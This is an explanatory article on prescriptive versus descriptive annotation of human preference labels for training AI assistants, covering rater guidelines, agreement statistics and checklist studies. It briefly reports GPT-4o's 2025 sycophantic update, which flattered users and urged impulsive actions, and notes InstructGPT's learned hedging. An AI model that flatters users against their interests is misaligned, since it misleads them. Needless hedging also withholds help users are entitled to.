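# Prescriptive and Descriptive Annotation for Subjective Preference Labels

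## What is the difference between prescriptive and descriptive annotation?

Prescriptive and descriptive annotation are two ways of collecting human judgments as data for machine learning. In prescriptive annotation, annotators all apply one written standard, whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive annotation, they give their own judgments, and their disagreements are part of the data. The distinction comes from research on hate speech and other abusive language online, where people often disagree about the right label. It also matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which developers train partly on human judgments about which of two responses is better. The people who make these judgments, or the models that stand in for them, are called raters. A preference label records that a rater judged one response better than another or gave a response a certain score.

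### One pair of responses, two questions

In an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave, a user asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. One response notes the heavy regulation and competitive market, then offers a structured plan. The other begins with ethical concerns the founder should address first, then lists questions to consider.

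Suppose a developer shows both responses to a rater and asks, "Which do you prefer?" Raters can disagree without either being mistaken. Someone who thinks cigarettes kill too many people may well prefer the second response, while someone who dislikes lectures from software will choose the first.

Now suppose the developer gives the raters a written policy, the Spec's section on assuming best intentions, and asks which response fits it better. Under that section, the assistant should assume requests are well-intentioned and not judge the user. OpenAI marks the business plan as compliant and the ethical questions as a violation, so both raters should choose the plan. The rater who would rather nobody helped a tobacco company has to set that view aside, and a vote for the ethical questions would now be an error.

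The rater who dislikes lectures picks the plan under both instructions, so the stored prompt, chosen response and rejected response are the same each time. Under the descriptive instruction, that record is evidence about a person's preference, but under the prescriptive one it is evidence about whether a response complies with a document.

The two questions lead to different answers more often on some prompts than on others. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference, while a model ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is rough because the Spec leaves many cases open and the model was trained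 on human preference data, which may have biased its interpretation of the Spec towards popular opinion.

### From a label to a change in the assistant

Developers usually apply preference labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two main parts of this process. Developers first train a reward model, which converts raters' preferences into a numerical score for a response. They then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

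The reward model normally rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater chooses the first is:

P(first chosen) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The reward model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If it scores the business plan and the ethical questions equally, it predicts a 50% chance that raters choose either one. If it scores the plan two points higher, it predicts that raters choose the plan 88% of the time. Training minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. When the rater chose the plan, the penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the plan leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two. Each label therefore pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the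 rejected one's. Over many pairs, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the features that chosen responses tend to share, and the assistant then produces more of them. The assistant will learn to get on with the task if enough labels favour the plan, or to raise ethical questions first if enough favour the questions.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives a variant that replaces the scores in the same formula with the assistant's own probabilities relative to those of a reference model. Both versions use the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, but not the question the rater was answering.

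On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). A thumbs-up involves no written standard, so it mostly records that a user liked something. Because OpenAI blames a combination of changes, we can't tell from this episode how much the clicks alone did.

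### The two paradigms

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing). They define the descriptive paradigm as one that encourages raters' subjectivity, so that the dataset works as a fine-grained survey of individual beliefs. The prescriptive paradigm discourages subjectivity and asks raters to encode one specific belief, which written guidelines spell out, ideally with definitions, examples and edge cases.

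The terms "prescriptive" and "descriptive" come from linguistics and ethics. A descriptive linguist studies how people use language, while a prescriptive grammar sets rules for how they should use it. Descriptive ethics studies the moral judgments people make, and prescriptive ethics considers how people ought to act. The ethical sense can cause confusion. A rater who thinks an assistant *ought* to warn people off the tobacco business is making a prescriptive judgment in the ethical sense, but a dataset that collects such judgments is descriptive because it reports what people think. A rater who applies a company's policy is doing prescriptive annotation, but may have no moral opinion about the matter.

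Röttger and colleagues treat neither paradigm as superior. They list benefits and difficulties for each, mostly with evidence from toxicity and hate-speech labelling.

A descriptive dataset shows how different raters judge the same content. In toxicity studies, non-Black raters were more likely to label African American English as toxic. In another study, people in eight countries disagreed strongly about sexually explicit language, but in every country they saw support for mass murder as very harmful. Developers can also train on this disagreement, for example by modelling each rater separately or by using the share of raters who chose each label instead of a single correct answer. They can then compare a finished model's decisions with the range of raters' opinions to estimate how acceptable users would find them.

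These uses raise the same problems as opinion polling. Somebody has to decide whose views the data should represent and then recruit enough of those people. Getting a representative spread on every item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. One toxicity study had 641 raters, but only 15 examples. It is also hard to tell a difference of view from a label error, meaning a slip or a misread instruction that the rater would withdraw on a careful second look. Finally, standard training methods are designed for one label per item, so developers aggregate several raters' labels by majority vote or averaging. This can discard the minority opinions that the data was supposed to capture. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) raises the same concern about preference data for assistants, where it considers the judgments inherently subjective.

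Asking raters for reasons can help separate opinions from mistakes. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from the same group of about 1,000 people who took part in OpenAI's collective alignment survey. After ranking the responses, participants rated possible criteria for a good response from −10 to +10 and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one positively rated criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. These criteria reflect a real conflict about what the response should contain. The team discarded other entries, such as "+1" or "I like this", as failures to follow the instructions.

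Prescriptive annotation suits a developer who already knows what the model should do. For example, a social media company's moderation model has to follow the company's content policy, however much people dispute it. Prescriptive annotation also makes quality control easier, because a disagreement between raters means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. And because the standard is written down, other people can read and challenge it if the company publishes it.

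Writing a good standard takes knowledge of the subject and the data, and no standard covers every case. Even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. The standard's writers also have to choose which belief to encode, and may disregard minority views if they leave marginalised people out of the process. Raters then need training and enough time per item to consult the guidelines; those for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Raters still have discretion where the written principles conflict or don't cover a case, and implicit biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit. In one study of hate-speech labelling, targeted instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in the labels.

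Röttger and colleagues argue that a dataset has no clear use if its makers never chose between prescriptive and descriptive annotation, because it neither captures an interpretable range of beliefs nor consistently encodes one belief. Their example of a mixed design is a hate-speech dataset with eleven detailed criteria, some of which call for personal judgment, such as whether a post "uses a *problematic* hashtag". If two raters disagree about that hashtag, nobody can tell whether one of them broke a rule or they hold different opinions.

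Their own review of existing datasets suggests that the distinction is a matter of degree. Of the eleven abuse datasets they examined, they judged five very aligned with one paradigm, four moderately aligned and two not clearly aligned with either. Saying that mixed labels have "no clear use" may also be a little strong, since a developer can train a model on them and it may work tolerably well. But the developer can't say whose standard the model follows, or what a disagreement in the data means.

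### What agreement between raters measures

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is a percentage: take every pair of raters on every item and count how many pairs match. This makes raters look better than they are, since two people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for groups of raters, corrects for that:

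κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that two labels match if we draw them at random from the whole dataset. It equals the sum of the squares of each label's share of the total. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and negative values mean less than chance.

Say three raters compare four pairs of responses, choosing A or B each time:

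| Pair | Votes for A | Votes for B | Share of rater pairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Observed agreement is the average of the last column, 0.67. A and B each received six of the twelve votes, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other, as often happens with safety labels (judgments that a prompt or response is harmful or breaks a content policy). If raters call 90% of responses safe, chance agreement is 82%, and a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.17. With an even split between safe and unsafe, the same raw agreement would give 0.70. So kappas from different datasets are not directly comparable.

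If the raters were applying a written policy, the 0.33 means something went wrong on pairs 2 and 3. The developer can check whether each dissenting rater missed a clause or the policy has a gap, then retrain the rater or rewrite the policy. In a test on Twitter posts, Röttger and colleagues got a kappa of 0.78 from raters with detailed hate-speech guidelines and 0.20 from raters who gave their personal view.

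If the raters were stating their own preferences, the same 0.33 may just mean that people are split on pairs 2 and 3. Röttger and colleagues hold that under the descriptive paradigm kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the raters worked or how good the dataset is. Some of the dissent may still come from carelessness, but kappa can't separate careless votes from considered ones. Under the prescriptive paradigm, high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, because raters who all misread a clause in the same way will agree perfectly.

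### Naming a quality and defining it

Hate-speech researchers at least know which quality they want to label. Developers of assistants first have to decide what to ask about. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, therefore added a second axis to the framework. An empty signifier, in political theory, is a term with no fixed meaning, which different groups fill in for themselves, and they think that "alignment" has become such a term. Their new axis is the choice of dimensions. A *broad* question asks which response is better overall, and a *specific* one asks about a named quality such as honesty. The original axis then determines who supplies the meaning. Kirk and colleagues use the resulting grid to sort real datasets, but the four cells are easiest to compare with four possible instructions for the tobacco pair:

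| | Descriptive: the rater supplies the meaning | Prescriptive: the guidelines supply the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | "Which response is better?" | "Which response is better? The better response completes the user's task and raises moral objections only if the user asks for them." |
| **Specific** | "Which response is more honest?" | "Which response is more honest? Mark a response down for false statements and for leaving out facts the user needs. Ignore moral commentary." |

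The bottom-left instruction leaves the rater with much the same problem as the one above it, though it looks more precise. One rater may take honesty to cover only what a response asserts, and call the two responses equal. Another may think an honest adviser brings up lung cancer unasked, and choose the response that opens with ethics. Raters who share the same values may still disagree about what "helpful", "harmless" or "honest" means, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists among the common failures of preference data. The paper recommends concrete rubrics with examples, and splitting a vague criterion such as "high quality" into narrower ones such as "accurate" and "complete". Splitting alone wouldn't be enough, since raters can also disagree about when a business plan is complete.

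The design in the top-right cell is workable because the guidelines settle the tobacco case even though the question is as general as it could be. A broad question can also capture qualities that the developer didn't think to list. However, Kirk and colleagues note that the label doesn't show why the rater chose as they did, and that raters may fall back on shortcuts such as the length of the response.

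Some qualities need more definition than others. Kirk and colleagues cite a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose entry for "horse" reads, in effect, that everyone can see what a horse is. Raters can likewise judge length without a definition, but they need one for harmlessness. Honesty may seem equally obvious until it conflicts with something else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", and gives its conflict with the company's rule about warmth as an example. The Spec resolves that conflict by allowing ordinary politeness but no white lies that amount to flattery against the user's interest. A rater who knows this rule can mark down a response that praises a user's bad poem as brilliant. Without the rule, the rater would have to decide how much tact an honest response allows.

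## What have AI developers told their raters to do?

In March and April 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a long account of how they had trained an assistant on preference labels. Both companies wanted the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI's researchers told raters in writing what these words should mean, and chose raters partly for agreeing with the researchers. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what the words meant. Both accounts predate ChatGPT, but they are still among the fullest public records of what developers have told their raters.

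### OpenAI's InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that OpenAI trained to do what users ask. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers gave the contractors detailed instructions for each task, revised any that proved confusing, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

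The researchers also screened the raters. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared these labels with their own. Candidates then wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing score of 6.

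The instructions printed in the paper come from the final evaluations, not from training. They define helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, with examples. A helpful response shouldn't assume that "football" means American football. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful response rejects the premise. When the qualities conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually take priority over helpfulness. Raters should prefer the more helpful response only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice.

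During training, however, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first. The researchers say that any other order would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. Choosing a helpful but harmful response could therefore follow the training instructions but violate the evaluation instructions.

They stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful" because answering took too much guesswork about how customers would use the text. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content.

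A sensible instruction can have side effects. OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, and its researchers suspect that this helped teach InstructGPT to hedge. In one example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the raters' preferences and to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and that the customers who supplied most of the prompts also had an influence. They don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

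The standard was incomplete, though. In borderline cases, raters using the printed instructions choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the judgment is descriptive even though the document is prescriptive. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that raters who must check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own understanding or the community's. That criticism seems harsh, given that the instructions go on to define those terms over a page, but it fits the borderline cases well.

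### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues say that they did not aim to "define or prescribe" the terms "helpful" and "harmless". They collected labels for each in a separate task. In one, raters asked the assistant for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, called red-teaming, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers did not tell raters how to rank helpfulness against harmlessness. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how raters use the discretion that such gaps leave.

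Anthropic's researchers spot-checked the writing of the most prolific raters and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, rather than filtering raters by agreement. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. They also tried having raters review one another's conversations. Raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so filtering by agreement could have removed some of the best raters.

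The helpfulness instructions were more directive than this suggests. Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful". In a page of expanded instructions, it told them to distrust web links, never to reward the assistant for claiming to have looked something up, and to expect a polite refusal of highly inappropriate requests. The page includes an example in which a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. Anthropic faulted one response for inventing a statistic and another for mentioning a son who is good with animals. It faulted a third for asking the user to describe the pets, because the assistant doesn't need to know, so a rater who liked being asked had to set that preference aside.

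Anthropic's staff also discussed difficult edge cases with selected raters on Slack. Coyne thinks these discussions diluted the raters' own judgment with the company's, though perhaps unavoidably. The helpfulness data therefore reflects both, and is probably closer to the middle of the prescriptive–descriptive axis than the researchers' description implies.

Raters had much more freedom on harm. The audit *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) sorted their red-teaming prompts into ten topics. Most concerned racist, violent or illegal material, but one group was irrelevant and included a question about whether time only flows forward. These prompts show what raters thought might provoke harm, but they don't directly show how raters chose between two responses. They also don't show whether the person who asked about time had an unusual idea of harm or made little effort.

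### Why the agreement figures don't compare

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time, which they call poor compared with InstructGPT and other recent work. Chance would give 50%. The two papers measured different kinds of agreement, so OpenAI's higher figure may not be due to its written instructions. An earlier OpenAI project, *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, measured both kinds.

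| Dataset | Whose labels the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened raters with one another | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% |
| WebGPT | Raters with one another | 73% |
| WebGPT | Researchers with raters | 74% |
| Anthropic | Researchers with raters | about 63% |

Raters can agree closely with one another while disagreeing with the researchers who hired them. InstructGPT's most comparable figure to Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and raters is its 75% cut-off, but that was a hiring threshold on a screening test, so it is weak evidence about the training labels.

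The tasks differed too. Anthropic's raters picked one of two responses in a conversation they were having themselves. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt that usually came from a customer, and could declare ties. Anthropic's figure comes from only about 320 comparisons. The researchers suspect these were a poor sample, because their reward model did several percentage points worse on them than on the full test set.

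In WebGPT, raters agreed with researchers about as often as with each other, which makes sense if both groups were applying the same detailed document. Where raters use their own idea of helpfulness, a researcher's choice is just one more opinion, and the 63% agreement measures how closely the raters' ideas happened to match Anthropic's.

The InstructGPT figures also don't show that screening made raters more consistent, since unscreened raters agreed with one another more often than screened raters did. To isolate the effect of instructions, researchers have to vary the instructions while keeping the items the same, as Röttger and colleagues did with Twitter posts.

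### Other datasets, and some mixed ones

Kirk and colleagues place WebGPT in the specific, prescriptive cell of their grid. OpenAI gave its raters a video and a detailed document to "minimize label noise". The researchers thought that judging whether answers were true would be difficult and subjective, so they asked raters whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. Raters made their final choice using a ranked list of criteria, with unsupported information at the top, but were still told to use their best judgment. For a separate comparison with reference answers from an existing dataset, OpenAI gave much shorter instructions, asking raters which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful.

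The safety labelling for Google's conversational model, described in *LaMDA* (2022), belongs in the same cell. Three raters judged each response against the company's safety objectives. Four specialists had first labelled 100 conversations, citing an objective for each judgment, to see how much agreement to expect.

Public chatbot voting is broad and descriptive. On the site that Kirk and colleagues discuss, visitors choose the better of two responses, call a tie or reject both, without being given a definition of "better". OpenAI's summarisation work is broad but prescriptive, because OpenAI asked raters to choose the best summary and explained at length what makes a summary good.

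Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) takes a descriptive approach. The researchers didn't define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective, and asked three reviewers per conversation to rate how far 1,000 attacks had succeeded in making the assistant "say something bad". Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 when they included the attackers' own ratings. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers. They called this "poor to fair" agreement, although a low kappa needn't be a fault in descriptive data. The researchers also used raters' choices between responses to train a model that gives each response a single harmlessness score.

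Kirk and colleagues found a plainer contradiction in a 2019 summarisation paper by Ziegler and colleagues. On the same page, the paper calls evaluating summaries subjective and discusses averaging more labels to cope with the "noise", though it adds that this wouldn't solve every difficulty. Averaging helps if raters make random mistakes about the same thing. If one rater wants a short summary and another wants a complete one, the average may suit neither.

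### What developers have disclosed since

Anthropic soon changed its method in *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022. People still labeled responses for helpfulness, but a model labeled them for harmlessness by applying written principles. This was partly a move to prescriptive annotation. But Kirk and colleagues point out that some of the principles are instructions to find anything "harmful, unethical, or socially biased," with no definition of those words. The model has to interpret them itself, much as Anthropic's human raters had done.

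Developers have since published much less about their human raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites it as evidence that major developers almost entirely stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

That date is slightly too early. In its July 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta said that raters had separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. It also described testing whether the people who wrote example responses understood the guidelines, and telling them to put harmlessness first when a prompt might lead to a problematic response. Those two details may not apply to the raters who compared responses. Chalkidis's own text places most of the useful information in 2022 and 2023, and finds that disclosure then fell sharply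 or stopped.

The later documents that Chalkidis quotes bear this out, with some exceptions:

- **OpenAI:** The GPT-4 report briefly describes the InstructGPT method and refers readers to the earlier work. The GPT-5 documents say that OpenAI trained the models to follow its safety policies, but not how it used human labels, if it used any.
- **Anthropic:** The Claude 3 and Claude 4 documents say that contractors choose preferred outputs and evaluate them on a broad range of criteria. This describes the job, not the guidelines.
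- **Google:** The first Gemma report says little more than that the company collected pairs of preferences from human raters.
- **Alibaba:** The Qwen2.5 report is more forthcoming. It lists six labelling criteria, including truthfulness, conciseness and "debiasing", with a short paragraph on each.

Developers may still give raters detailed instructions. Chalkidis could only count what companies publish, and a rater working on GPT-5 may have had a long manual or a single question. The survey suggests several reasons besides secrecy why companies publish so little: reports now concentrate on new capabilities, there may be little new to say about human feedback, and models do more of the labelling. If a model is the rater, its instructions are a prompt, so a company that publishes its constitution may reveal part of what the rater was applying.

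A published specification is weaker evidence of what developers told human raters. OpenAI's Model Spec resembles rater guidelines in its use of paired examples, but it doesn't show what instructions raters received. OpenAI's collective alignment survey asked people for their own preferences, but it was a public consultation, and OpenAI may not label its ordinary training data the same way.

The clearest recent instruction to human raters comes from a research dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had 3,603 people in five countries compare responses, with instructions to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric.

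Developers' practice in 2026 is harder to establish because Chalkidis's survey ends with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the main company papers that Coyne analyses date from 2019 to 2022. Academic researchers have become more open about at least one basic detail, the total number of raters. They stated it in 68% of cases between 2022 and 2025, up from about 50% in the previous four years, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026).

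AI developers are less careful about the standard raters apply, even when the rater is a model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that many had taken their criteria for harm from an earlier dataset, classifier or prompt instead of defining harm themselves. When they ran the papers' automated evaluators on identical outputs, the verdicts sometimes differed. Some evaluators counted any response that wasn't a refusal as harmful, while others counted only responses that could plausibly cause harm. The choice of evaluator could change the conclusions drawn from comparing models.

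## How much do written guidelines change the labels?

Detailed guidelines can make raters agree much more often, but a one-sentence definition may make no difference. Both claims rest on the Twitter experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful.

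### Three sets of instructions for the same posts

The researchers asked the first group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told them to disregard what other people might think. They asked the second group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, told them to set their own feelings aside, and linked to detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second, but got a short definition instead of the guidelines. It defined hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, such as women, or people for belonging to one.

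| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement | Implied share of the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 0.67 | about 20% |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 0.71 | about 17% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 0.68 | about 20% |

Two raters who gave their own views disagreed on about one post in four. With full guidelines, they disagreed on about one in sixteen.

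The last two columns follow from the published figures, because the formula for kappa can be rearranged:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

For the group with full guidelines, chance agreement is (0.937 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.71. The balance between the two labels barely changed, so the guidelines did not raise raw agreement just by making one label far more common. If kappa had stayed at 0.20, the small rise in chance agreement would have lifted raw agreement to only about 77%, not 94%.

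Raters in the third group agreed with each other no more than raters in the first, and the same posts tended to cause disagreement within both groups. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when the question sounds like one about policy. A developer who asks which response "meets our standard for harmlessness" and adds a sentence of definition may therefore be collecting raters' opinions.

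The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the guidelines, though, because the prompt printed for the third group also leaves out the second group's sentence asking for objective judgments. Omitting one sentence seems unlikely to account for such a large jump, but the design can't rule it out. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the guidelines, such as the definitions or the examples, had an effect.

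The posts were also unusually hard. To encourage disagreement, the researchers chose 200 posts that had split three raters two to one in an older dataset. Guidelines would probably increase agreement less on a random sample, where more posts would be obvious to everyone.

### Higher agreement without better labels

Under a written standard, a correct label is the one a careful reader of the standard would give. Röttger and colleagues report how often raters agreed with one another, but not how often their labels were correct in this sense.

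The figures do show that guidelines can lead annotators to agree on different labels than earlier raters chose. Majorities in the older dataset had called exactly half of the 200 posts hateful. With full guidelines, one label received only about 17% of the votes. We can't tell from the agreement figures which label it was, but either way at least a quarter of the posts must have changed majority label. The original raters had worked from a brief and partly subjective definition, so their labels can't be assumed correct either.

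Han and Kim (2026) measured both kinds of agreement in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Five AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored outputs from three benchmarks that already had human labels. The researchers split each benchmark's rubric into clauses and had one of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the clauses that the models disagreed about most. They also had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses as a control.

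On SummEval, a set of news summaries, rewriting the rubric's contested clauses raised agreement among the models from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works for rating scales. The models' correlation with human experts didn't detectably change (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021), so the models had apparently converged on a reading of the rubric that was no closer to the experts'. On the other two benchmarks, which cover medical conversations and chat about set topics, neither kind of agreement improved by the researchers' criteria.

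Examples in guidelines may have a similar effect on people. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) reports Parmar and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers reproduced recurring patterns from the examples in their instructions. Models trained on the resulting data then failed to generalise beyond those patterns.

### Asking about features and asking about the rule

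Guidelines often replace one hard question with several easier ones. A developer can ask annotators whether a comment contains a threat, an obscenity or an attack on someone's religion, then use software to determine from their answers whether it breaks the rules. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking annotators directly whether the comment breaks the rules.

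They invented four rules, each of which prohibits three features. An item breaks the rule if it has any one of them.

| Setting | Prohibited features | Extra violations when computed from features |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or skirts | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
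| Dogs in apartments | Large; poorly groomed; appears aggressive | 15–20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. In one condition, raters who had not seen the rule said whether each feature was present, and the researchers applied the rule to their answers. In the other, raters read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

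The two procedures should be logically equivalent, but the first produced more violation labels in all four settings. Raters who had seen the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. For example, a rater might call a dog large when asked only about its size, but decide it isn't that large when asked whether it should be barred from the building.

Items varied a lot around the average. Only 3.5% of the forum comments received significantly different verdicts in the two conditions, compared with 37.8% of the meals and 63% of the meals whose features raters disagreed about. Of the four settings, the comments are the most similar to an assistant's responses, so 3.5% may be the better guide for preference labels.

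Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether raters who saw the rule judged differently because they knew more about the situation. "High skin exposure," for example, could mean one thing in an office and another in a nightclub. The researchers told another set of raters what the features were for, without giving them the rule. These raters' verdicts still differed from those of raters who judged the rule directly, and the share of comments with significantly different verdicts rose to about 10%. Asking whether items complied with the rule, instead of whether they violated it, made no significant difference. Neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

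The researchers suspect that raters give close cases the benefit of the doubt when a verdict might harm someone. A wrong verdict could cause a dog's owner to lose their home, whereas misjudging the dog's size is only a factual error. This explanation fits the results, although the experiment didn't test it directly.

Their terminology is easy to misread. They call the feature questions "descriptive" and the questions about the rule "normative", so "descriptive" in their paper means factual, not that raters give their own preferences. They classify both of Röttger and colleagues' paradigms as descriptive, arguing that both ask for assessments of subjective facts, such as whether a post is hateful. That seems debatable when raters are asked whether a post meets written criteria.

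Both conditions lean towards prescriptive annotation by Röttger and colleagues' definitions, because the researchers chose the features and wrote the rules. But the rules were short, and raters had to decide for themselves what counted as large or aggressive. Guidelines that defined a large dog by its weight might well narrow the gap.

The gap also appeared in models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested how well they predicted people's direct judgments about the rules. Classifiers trained on the feature answers were less accurate and reported more false violations. Using these labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20–40% label noise or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For the forum comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger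 model.

The noise figure compares effects and doesn't mean that 20–40% of the feature answers were wrong. The test also favours classifiers trained on direct judgments, because it treats those judgments as correct. The researchers defend that choice by arguing that automated systems are supposed to reproduce human verdicts, but they leave open whether people should judge the facts or the violation first.

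The design also has weaknesses. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary data. They recruited for the conditions in successive batches instead of randomly assigning people from one pool, though the difference remained when they controlled for age and gender.

### What this could mean for checklists

Evaluations of AI assistants often use checklists. In HealthBench, the source of the medical conversations in Han and Kim's test, a model checks responses against criteria written by physicians. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't study assistants or model raters, so applying their facts-versus-rules result to such checklists is an inference.

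Suppose a policy says that a response must not be insulting, threatening or obscene. A rater might tick "insulting" for a response that gently teases the user, yet say that it follows the policy. If software fails any response with a tick, it will fail this one even though the rater would pass it. An assistant trained on those labels could become more cautious than the people who wrote the policy intended.

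Ordinary mistakes would add to this. If raters wrongly tick each of three items 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, 27% of acceptable responses will fail. With ten items, the figure rises to 65%. A checklist that averages its items would be less affected, because one mistaken tick changes the score only a little.

Preference labels are partly protected from a harsh checklist because they depend on the difference between two responses. If the checklist is equally harsh on both, the better one still wins. But if one response has more borderline features, as a frank or detailed answer to a sensitive question might, the checklist would favour the blander one, even if raters would have said that both complied.

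Tests of checklists on assistant responses had more favourable results, though they concerned quality, not rule-breaking. In *TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote a checklist for each user request. Agreement between people scoring the responses rose from 0.194 to 0.256 when they used these checklists. That is still low, and the gain is much smaller than the one from detailed guidelines on the Twitter posts. Checklists also increased how often model raters exactly matched human preferences, from 46.4% to 52.2%.

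Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, compared six ways of generating checklists across models of eight sizes. Using checklists selectively, rather than every time, tended to improve performance in comparisons between two responses.

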